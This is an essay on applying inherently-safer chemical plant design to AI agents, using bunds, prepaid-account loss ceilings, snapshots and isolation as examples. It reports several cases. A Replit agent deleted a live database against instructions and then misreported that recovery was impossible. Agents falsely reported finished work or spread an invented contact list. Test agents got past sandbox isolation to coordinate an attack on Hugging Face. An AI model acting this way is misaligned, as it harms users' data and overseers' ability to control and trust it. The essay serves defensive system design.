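A bund is a wall around a storage tank that holds whatever the tank spills. British guidance recommends a bund that can hold 110% of the tank's volume, but even a bund of that size can let liquid escape. HSE's *Secondary containment* warns that someone may leave the bund's drain valve open or fail to remove rainwater. If the tank bursts, its contents can also surge over the wall. *Bund Effectiveness in Preventing Escalation of Tank Farm Fires* (Davies, Harding and colleagues, 1995) estimated that 63% of the liquid in a typical large petrol tank would surge over a two-metre bund. The pool would then reach a radius of 500 metres instead of 46.

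They also examined 51 recorded accidents at tanks with bunds. The accident spread to another tank in 14 of the 15 cases where several tanks shared a bund, and in 6 of the 17 where each tank had its own. People are more likely to record accidents that spread, so both rates are probably too high, but the gap between them is large. Nicholas (2017) quotes official British advice to prefer individual bunds. Dividing a stock among several small units therefore helps much less if a failure in one can reach the rest.

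Distance can protect neighbouring equipment without a wall. HSE's *Plant Layout* recommends spacing plants so that even the worst explosion in one would not damage the next.

Error tolerance can come from the choice of material as well as from strong pipework. Waterworks can use sulphuric acid to control the acidity of drinking water, but a fault could add too much. Kletz points out that they can use carbon dioxide instead, which can't be overdosed because the excess won't dissolve.

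### Passive or inherent?

Engineers disagree about whether features that limit the damage from a failure are inherently safer. Hendershot classed a vessel that can contain a runaway reaction as passive, because the pressure can still occur. Ellis, in *Making Facilities Safer by Design*, says a similar vessel eliminates the hazard, and HSE counts thicker walls and safe distances as inherently safe methods.

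The disagreement is mostly about whether the hazard is the pressure in a vessel or the possibility that this pressure will burst it. A thick wall only controls the pressure, but it eliminates the possibility of a burst at that pressure. Kletz wanted designers to limit effects by changing the reaction conditions or the energy available, "not by adding something on". The four-part test also covers how easily someone can undo the protection. Moving a tank closer to its neighbour means rebuilding part of the plant, whereas anyone can open a bund's drain valve.

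### A ceiling on losses

Suppose the company lets an agent buy office supplies from a prepaid account. The account provider's system declines any purchase above $50 and any purchase after the twentieth of the day. The most the agent can spend is

$50 × 20 = $1,000 a day

whatever the model does. The ceiling is the same whether the agent misreads a price or obeys a fraudster. However, this is true only if the account itself enforces both limits. If they appear only in the agent's instructions, or in software that the agent can edit, there is no ceiling.

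An agent limited only to $50 a purchase could make a thousand purchases, so its total spending needs a limit too. Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) warn in *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* that an agent can break a forbidden task into steps that each look harmless, so a limit on single actions is rarely enough.

A daily spending limit of $1,000 doesn't cap the total loss. If nobody notices a faulty agent for 30 days, the company could lose $30,000. If the account holds only $1,000 and a clerk has to add more by hand, the loss stops at $1,000 until the clerk adds money, even if every spending limit fails. Keeping the balance low reduces what Kletz would call the inventory, whereas spending limits are safeguards added to control it. An automatic top-up or an overdraft would remove this protection.

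Hendershot writes that designers should ideally reduce a hazardous inventory until releasing all of it would do no significant damage. The company can apply this by choosing a balance it could afford to lose and checking whether the agent can still do its work. If the agent usually makes 12 purchases a day averaging $30 each, it spends $360 a day, so a $1,000 balance is plenty. A clerk can make the occasional larger purchase, such as a $400 chair.

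The ceiling covers only the money in the account. A $20 purchase might commit the company to an expensive contract, and the agent could order something dangerous for less than $50. The ceiling also applies to each account separately, so thirty agents with an account each could together lose $30,000 a day. If they shared one account, they could lose only $1,000, but a single faulty agent could then stop the other 29 from buying anything.

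### Actions that someone can reverse

A company can also limit damage by making an agent's actions reversible. Software engineers have four common ways to do this.

| Method | How it works | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Staging | The agent changes a copy, and someone checks the changes before applying them | The checker misses a mistake |
| Snapshot | Software saves the state of the system at intervals | Someone notices the mistake after the company has deleted the snapshot |
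| Transaction | A database makes a group of changes together or not at all | The changes are complete but wrong |
| Undo | A second action reverses the first | Someone has already acted on the first, or no reverse action exists |

Suppose the invoice agent handles 200 invoices in an eight-hour day and software takes a snapshot every hour. If a clerk notices a serious mistake at once, restoring the last snapshot loses the work on at most 25 invoices. If the clerk notices after three days, restoring the last snapshot from before the mistake loses the work on 600 invoices, most of it correct. If the company keeps snapshots for a week and the clerk notices after ten days, no remaining snapshot predates the mistake.

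In 2024 Shishir Patil and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, designed GoEX, a system for running actions that language models propose. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the action in advance, so the system should let them see the result and undo the action if they don't want it. GoEX can restore a saved state or run a command that reverses the action. Restoring a saved state is more dependable if a model has to write the reverse command, because the model could get that wrong too.

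Measurements of recovery are scarce. In 2025 Boyang Yan tested a prototype that saves an agent's files before risky commands, and reported that it restored the files after every failed attempt and added about 14.5% to the time each transaction took. The same year, researchers including a team at IBM described Stratus, a group of agents that repair cloud services and undo a repair if it makes the service worse. Stratus solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents. Both results come from test systems in which software could detect the failure and reverse every change, so they are little evidence of how well recovery would work in an office where a wrong payment looks like a correct one.

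### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an AI agent from Replit, a programming tools company. He had told the agent to make no further changes without permission. It still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies.

The agent was working directly on live data, so its mistake took effect at once. In a staging environment, it would have deleted a copy. Lemkin's instruction didn't prevent the deletion because nothing outside the model enforced it.

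The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could restore the database. He tried the rollback function anyway, and it worked. An agent's account of the damage is a poor guide to whether someone can repair it. Bellay and colleagues give the example of an agent that completes two steps of a five-step task and reports completing all five. A recovery system should therefore keep its own record of changes, stored where the agent can't edit or delete it.

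Replit's chief executive announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. This separation addresses the cause more directly than giving the AI a better instruction would.

### What nobody can undo

Some actions have no reverse, however good the software is:

- An agent discloses a secret. The company can delete its copy of the message, but not what the recipient has read.
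- An agent pays a fraudster who has moved the money on.
- An agent deletes both the data and the backups.
- An agent publishes a model's parameters, and other people download them.
- A robot injures someone.

Disclosure is probably the most common of these in office work. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, cites tests in which models summarized meetings between several parties and leaked private information in roughly 40% of cases, even when instructed to protect it. The company could hold outgoing letters for an hour so that a clerk can cancel a bad one. This makes sending a letter reversible during that hour, but only if the clerk reads the letters.

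### Designing for the worst output

NSPE, an American society of engineers, treats error tolerance as part of simplification and describes it as design that is forgiving of errors. Pipework, for example, has to withstand the highest pressure that could arise, however rarely it does. An error-tolerant AI system similarly has to withstand the worst output its model could produce, not just the typical one.

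The company's payment function accepts amounts up to €5,000. If the agent pays 200 invoices a day, averaging €300 each, it pays out €60,000 a day. If it paid €5,000 to the wrong supplier every time, it would pay out €1 million a day, and every command would still be in the right format. The function doesn't limit the number of payments either, so in the worst case the agent empties the account.

If losing €1 million would ruin a company, it could keep only €100,000 in the account its AI agent uses to pay invoices. A normal day's payments would leave €40,000 of that. The agent's average error rate wouldn't show the need for this limit, because an agent that handles nearly every invoice accurately could still empty the account on one bad day.

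Bellay and colleagues draw a similar approach from research on human error, which treats mistakes as "unavoidable but manageable". Airlines train their pilots, but aircraft and procedures are also designed on the assumption that pilots will sometimes make mistakes. A developer can likewise train an agent to make fewer mistakes and design the rest of the system to handle those it still makes.

### When one agent's mistake becomes another's fact

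In a team of agents, a mistake can spread from one agent to the next, as fire can spread between tanks that share a bund. Reid and colleagues describe a study by Barrak of teams in which one agent plans, another carries out the plan and a third criticizes the result. A flawed plan was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

The AI Village is a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model invented a list of 93 contacts there. When it asked another agent to look the list up, that agent created an empty file with a suitable name. Other agents then treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

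The agents in this case used models from different companies, but the error still spread. A record of who created the file, and from what source, might have stopped it. If code looked up each supplier's details in the records, as the restricted payment function does, a false detail would not get past the first hand-off unless an agent had already put it in the records.

Stopping the agent that made the original mistake may not be enough. Reid and colleagues point out that agents it delegated work to can keep running after it stops. A shutdown control therefore has to stop all of those agents too.

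### Many systems, one model

Unconnected systems can also fail together. If many companies use the same model, one weakness in it can affect all of them at once.

Suppose 500 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. On average, five will have one. If the failures are independent, more than 12 companies will have one in only about one year in 500. If the failures all depend on one flaw in a shared model, all 500 companies will have one in one year out of 100, and none will in the other 99. The average is still five a year, but insurers, banks and repair staff could cope with 12 failures much more easily than with 500.

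Switching to a different model helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which Elliot Kim and others compared more than 350 language models. When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If two models picked independently among three equally likely wrong answers to a four-choice question, they would agree only a third of the time.

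Loss ceilings have an advantage over redundancy because they don't depend on failures being independent. If each of 500 companies can lose at most $1,000 a day from its agent's account, their combined loss can't exceed $500,000 a day, even if every agent fails in the same hour.

### Separation in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills. It meant to isolate them from one another, but some found a way to communicate and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.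 These counts are approximate, partly because the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox, but the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software, and nobody had designed that service to keep its users apart. More than 50 agents joined the exchange within a few hours of the first message, and together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Unlike dividing a stock of explosive, dividing work among agents does little to limit damage if the agents can pool their results.

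According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had rebuilt the shared service earlier in July after an outage, which happened to delete an earlier set of messages. Agents began a new exchange on 8 July anyway, because the rebuilt service still let them reach one another.

The test also lacked error tolerance. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI now trains its models to recognize a broken task and stop, which makes this behaviour less likely but doesn't limit what happens if an agent carries on.

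OpenAI reports that the instructions and software around its public products can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. With so many agents, even that may not be enough. If 1 in 50 of 20,000 agents would attack something, a hundredfold reduction cuts the number from 400 to four, but those four may recruit others if they can communicate with them. Recruitment isn't certain, since some agents refused to take part in July.

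To separate agents, a designer should start by listing what they share. A single service shared by 1,200 agents can connect each one to the other 1,199. If each group of 20 agents had its own copy of the service and no other connection, an agent could reach only 19 others. OpenAI says it is building controls so that one compromised workload or service doesn't by itself give access to the internet or to other internal networks. This resembles giving each tank its own bund, though the protection will depend on how well the controls work.

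### Limited effects under the four-part test

The hazard differs from case to case, but in each the designer tries to cut how much one failure can damage.

| Measure | Does harm fall even when safeguards fail? | What undoes the cut | Comparison with inherently safer design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small prepaid balance | Yes, for money spent from the account | Adding money | Holds in part |
| Limits on each purchase and each day | No, because the limits are the safeguard | Editing a setting | Only verbal |
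| Work on a copy, with no access to live data | Yes, for the live data | Giving the agent access | Holds in part |
| Snapshots and undo | No, because recovery is the safeguard | Deleting the snapshots | Only verbal |
| Agents on separate machines with no connection | Yes for failures that spread, no for a weakness they share | Installing a connection | Holds |
| A mixture of models | Only somewhat, because models share many errors | Choosing the same model again | Only verbal |

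Putting agents on separate machines limits the damage only from failures that would otherwise spread between them. The agents must also be able to do their jobs alone, which they can when processing 200 unrelated invoices but not when working on a project that needs a team. If agents instead share a machine, the only thing separating them is software, which is an active safeguard.

A prepaid balance falls short of inherently safer design only because adding money is so easy. The company could make that harder by keeping the rest of its money at a bank outside its systems, which would release it only to two named people. Someone could still persuade those two people, so this is a safeguard around the inventory of money, but it protects the reserve from an agent that has taken over the company's software.

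Ceilings work best for things that run out. An agent with $1,000 in its account can spend at most $1,000, but an agent that knows a confidential price can disclose it to any number of people. In the supplier disputes, the company can therefore firmly limit what the agent pays, but not what a supplier does with a letter after receiving it.

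## What happens when the principles are applied together to one system?

Following one of Kletz's principles often means compromising on another. For example, a plant can apply substitution by replacing a flammable, toxic solvent with carbon dioxide. But Hendershot points out that extraction with carbon dioxide needs high temperature and pressure, so the change removes a fire hazard and adds a pressure hazard. Similar conflicts appear when a company applies several principles to one AI system.

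### One vessel or several

A chemical company can carry out all the steps of a process in a single batch reactor or divide them among a sequence of simpler vessels. Hendershot compared the two designs in workshop slides from 2008. The single reactor needs fittings for every step, including steam, cooling water, refrigerated brine, a condenser and a large rupture disk (a plate that bursts to relieve pressure), and its design is a compromise among the needs of all the steps. Each simpler vessel can be designed for one operation, and nobody can heat a vessel with steam by mistake if it has no steam line.

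But material has to move between the vessels through pipes and valves that can leak. Turney gives an example of the opposite simplification, leaving out the stage that isolates a hazardous intermediate so that nobody has to store or transfer it. Splitting a process and merging its steps can therefore both count as simplification, and the designer has to decide whether wrong connections inside one vessel or leaks between several are the greater danger.

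### A smaller tank and more deliveries

Minimizing also has drawbacks. Hendershot's *A New Spin on Safety* describes a plant that replaces a 50,000-gallon storage tank with a 5,000-gallon one. The largest possible spill falls by a factor of ten, but the plant still uses as much of the material as before, so it will probably receive frequent truckloads instead of occasional rail cars. If it uses 500,000 gallons a year, it has to fill the large tank at least ten times or the small one at least 100 times, and operators can spill material each time they connect a hose. A late delivery is also more likely to shut the plant down because it has less in stock.

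As with cylinders and truckloads of toxic gas, the neighbours would prefer the smaller stock, and the operators might prefer fewer deliveries. Hendershot thinks both groups are right in such cases.

A smaller reactor can also become unstable faster. Hendershot compares a 20-cubic-metre batch reactor for nitration with a half-cubic-metre continuous one. In both, the mixture can detonate if it contains too much nitric acid. If the other feed stops while the acid keeps flowing, and the controls and interlocks fail, the mixture in the small reactor becomes unstable in about three minutes. An explosion in the small reactor would be smaller but might be more likely.

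### How engineers add up hazards

Engineers have developed indices to compare designs that are each safer in some respects. The Dow Fire and Explosion Hazard Index, which the process industry has used for decades, multiplies two numbers for each unit of a plant. The material factor reflects how much energy the most hazardous substance in the unit could release. The unit hazard factor combines penalties for features such as heat-producing reactions, poor access, corrosion and large quantities of flammable material. Halving the material factor therefore halves the index, whatever the penalties are.

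The Dow index needs details of the equipment, which designers often don't have when they choose the basic process. Heikkilä (1999), in *Inherent safety in process plant design*, a doctoral thesis, devised an index for that earlier stage. It adds scores for the chemistry, such as toxicity, to scores for the process, such as pressure. Five of its twelve sub-scores show how it works:

| Sub-score | Range | Lowest score | Highest score |
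|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory in the processing area | 0–5 | Up to 1 tonne | 500–1,000 tonnes |
| Toxicity, by the safe limit in air for an eight-hour exposure | 0–6 | Above 10,000 parts per million | 0.1 parts per million or less |
| Pressure | 0–4 | 0.5–5 bar | 200–1,000 bar |
| Corrosiveness | 0–2 | Ordinary carbon steel is good enough | Even stainless steel is not good enough |
| Process structure | 0–5 | A recommended design | A design with major accidents on record |

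Each sub-score uses the worst value in the process, so one very toxic substance sets the toxicity score even if everything else is harmless. For an acetic acid plant, Heikkilä gave the reaction section 29 points and the distillation section 19, not counting process structure. Of the ten-point difference, three points come from the heat of the reactions, three from carbon monoxide, two from higher pressure and two from a compressor.

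The range of each sub-score determines how much it can affect the total. Heikkilä based the ranges on a survey of eight experts and on her own judgement. She reports Hendershot's criticism that users of such totals must either accept the developer's view of how much each hazard matters or substitute their own and get results that can't be compared with anyone else's.

Changing the weights can reverse a decision. Suppose a new design cuts the inventory from 100 tonnes to 5 but raises the pressure from 4 bar to 60. On Heikkilä's scales, inventory falls from 3 points to 1 and pressure rises from 0 to 3, so the total rises by one point and the new design looks worse. If a company counts inventory double, the total falls by one point and the new design looks better.

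Heikkilä replies that any total needs weights, and that the Dow index has them too. She also advises designers to look at all the sub-scores, because two processes with the same total can have quite different hazards. Looking at the sub-scores seems the better use of an index because, as Hendershot says, no calculation can settle how a cancer risk from one material compares with a fire risk from another.

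### Four designs for an invented assistant

Suppose a company wants an assistant that reads its mail, answers customers and orders supplies. The company and all the figures are invented, and the comparison depends on these assumptions:

- The company receives 100 emails a day. Of these, 60 are general questions, 20 are about the sender's own order and 20 are unusual, such as complaints. Ten of the 100 come from addresses that aren't in its records.
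- It spends $400 a day on supplies, has $200,000 in the bank and keeps records on 5,000 customers.
- A large model gets 2% of its replies wrong. A small model and a classifier each get 5% wrong.
- A clerk answers the emails that the assistant can't, and takes five minutes over each.
- A limit is a safeguard if someone could switch it off and leave the rest of the system working. An action is absent if the system lacks the code, credential or connection for it.
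- In the worst case, every safeguard fails, the model produces the most harmful output it can for a whole day, and nobody adds money to any account.

The first design is a general agent that uses the large model. It can open every record, write to anyone, run code and pay from the bank account.

In the second design, software enforces four permission rules on the same agent. The agent may send messages only to addresses in the records, open only the record of the customer it is answering, and spend at most $100 per order and $500 per day. It may not run code.

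The third is a fixed workflow with a small model. Code gives the model one email and the sender's record, and sends the model's reply to that sender. The model keeps no notes between emails. Separately, it reads the staff's notes on stock and chooses items and quantities from one supplier's catalogue. Code charges these to the bank account, up to $500 a day, and has them delivered to the company.

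The fourth design uses narrow tools. A classifier chooses one of 20 standard replies to each email or passes the email to the clerk. The classifier has no access to customer records, so the clerk also answers questions about orders. Ordinary code reorders listed items when their stock count falls below a set level and pays from a prepaid account that never holds more than $1,000.

| | General agent | Agent with rules | Small model in a fixed workflow | Narrow tools and a prepaid account |
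|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can go wrong | About 2 wrong replies a day, and misuse of mail, records, code or money | The same, if a rule is wrong | About 4 wrong replies a day, false promises to customers, and absurd orders | About 3 wrong standard replies a day, and unneeded supplies |
| What is absent | None of these powers | None of these powers | Running code, choosing a recipient, and opening other customers' records | All of those, plus writing freely, all customer records and the bank account |
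| What is merely guarded | Nothing | Recipients, records, spending and code | Daily spending | Adding money to the account |
| Worst loss in a day if every safeguard fails | $200,000 and 5,000 customers' records | $200,000 and 5,000 customers' records | $200,000 spent on unwanted supplies, and any message to 100 senders | $1,000 spent on unwanted supplies, and 100 irrelevant replies |
| What it can no longer do | Nothing | Answer 10 emails a day from new addresses, or place orders above $100 | Answer 20 unusual emails a day, or use other suppliers | Answer 40 emails a day, or buy unlisted items |

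The permission rules make no difference to the worst loss. While they work, the agent can spend at most $500 a day, which is 400 times less than without them, but that whole improvement depends on the rules. Hendershot advises designers to ask four questions in order:

1. Can the design eliminate the hazard?
2. If not, can it reduce the hazard?
3. Do those changes create or increase other hazards?
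4. What safeguards do the remaining hazards need?

Kletz complains that engineers too often accept hazards and go straight to adding safeguards. A company does the same when it gives an AI agent broad access and then writes rules for the agent.

The fixed workflow protects the customers' records much better than it protects the company's money. A fraudster can't make the model send one customer's record to another, because the model never receives both. But the model can still order 4,000 office chairs at $50 each. That loss would be less serious than $200,000 in a fraudster's account, because the company would have the chairs and could probably return some.

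The narrow tools have the smallest worst-case loss, but the reduction in financial loss has little to do with AI. A general agent with the prepaid account instead of the bank account could also spend only $1,000, though it could still disclose 5,000 records. The company can therefore choose features separately rather than pick one of the four packages.

### What the company gives up

The best combination is probably the fixed workflow with the prepaid account, because the assistant can still answer 80 emails a day. The alternative is to give the prepaid account to the general agent, which makes fewer mistakes and can answer every email.

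Suppose each wrong reply costs $10, the clerk costs $30 an hour and the company works 250 days a year. The workflow makes two more mistakes a day than the general agent, which adds $5,000 a year. The clerk spends 100 minutes a day on the 20 unusual emails, which adds about $12,500. The workflow costs $17,500 a year more in total, or $3.50 for each of the 5,000 customers whose records it protects. The company pays for this but the customers get most of the benefit, so the company and its customers may disagree about whether the workflow is worthwhile, as the plant's operators and neighbours did about the tank.

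Like the smaller tank, the prepaid account has to be refilled more often. At $400 a day, the company spends $8,000 over 20 working days, so the clerk has to add $1,000 about eight times a month. With a balance of $10,000, once a month would be enough. Each time the clerk adds money, they might type an extra zero or act on a fraudster's request. A single mistaken order for $900 would also stop most purchases until the clerk added more money, just as a small tank can leave a plant without material.

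People are also tempted to connect narrow tools. Suppose one of the standard replies is an apology that an item is out of stock, and the company saves time by having the code reorder the item whenever the classifier selects that reply. Anyone who can email the company can now make it spend money. The prepaid account would limit the loss to $1,000, so it is worth keeping even when every tool seems harmless.

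Permission rules add parts to the system. If each of the four rules has a 1% chance of containing a mistake, there is about a 4% chance that at least one does. An agent with a broken rule is no more dangerous than one with the same access and no rules. But if the company gave the agent access to the bank account only because it trusted the rules, having neither the rules nor the access would have been safer.

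The reordering code is easy to read, but it may do its job worse than a model would. It orders more paper whenever the count falls below 20 boxes, even if the office is about to close for two weeks. A model that reads the staff's notes could account for the closure. The simple code is good enough for paper, since a few unnecessary boxes cost little, but it would be a worse choice for fresh food, which spoils.

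### What would an AI index measure?

An index for AI systems could borrow Heikkilä's method of scoring the worst case. It would score how much the system could reach if every safeguard failed, with separate sub-scores for money, records, possible recipients and other machines. The general agent would therefore score the same with or without its permission rules.

It would also need a sub-score for how easily someone could undo each limit. From hardest to easiest, the levels might be replacing hardware, retraining a model, issuing a new credential and editing a setting.

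Connections between parts are harder to score. Heikkilä scores process structure by comparing a design with a database of recommended designs and past accidents. An AI index could do the same with incidents such as the Replit deletion, but companies have used agents widely for only a few years, so the record is short. Heikkilä gives a design with no safety data 2 points out of 5 instead of 0, which would be a sensible rule for AI too.

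The index would also have to account for how much work each assistant does. Engineers usually compare processes that make the same product, but the four assistants answer different numbers of emails, from 60 to 100 a day. A fair comparison would therefore include the clerk, who also makes mistakes and has access to the records and the bank account.

The framework by Khoo and colleagues starts from a list of an agent's capabilities. A company scores each resulting risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood, then chooses controls for the risks that reach a threshold on both scales. In a worked example, an invented research agent has 38 possible risks. With thresholds of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, ten remain, and the company has to consider 17 controls.

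Listing a system's capabilities gives a company credit for leaving them out of the system, and scoring the risks before choosing controls is close to asking what would happen without safeguards. But the list doesn't show how large each capability is. The general agent and the narrow tools both spend money and send messages without review, although the general agent could lose $200,000 and the narrow tools $1,000. That difference would appear only in the impact scores, which the company's own staff assign.

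A more serious problem is that the likelihood threshold would remove a risk with the highest impact, 5, from the research agent's list if its likelihood were only 2. Kletz wanted designers to consider such catastrophic but unlikely failures when they decided how much hazardous material to keep. A company could correct this by keeping every risk with an impact of 5 on the list, however unlikely it seems.

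Khoo and colleagues also discuss a proposal by Engin and Hand (2025) to track AI systems on continuous scales of decision authority, autonomy and accountability. Khoo and colleagues find the idea appealing but doubt that organizations can measure these qualities accurately or decide where to set thresholds. Money and records are easier to count, so an index could start with them. Its designers would still have to choose weights before adding the two together, but a company that only wants to compare a few designs can avoid this by keeping the sub-scores separate.
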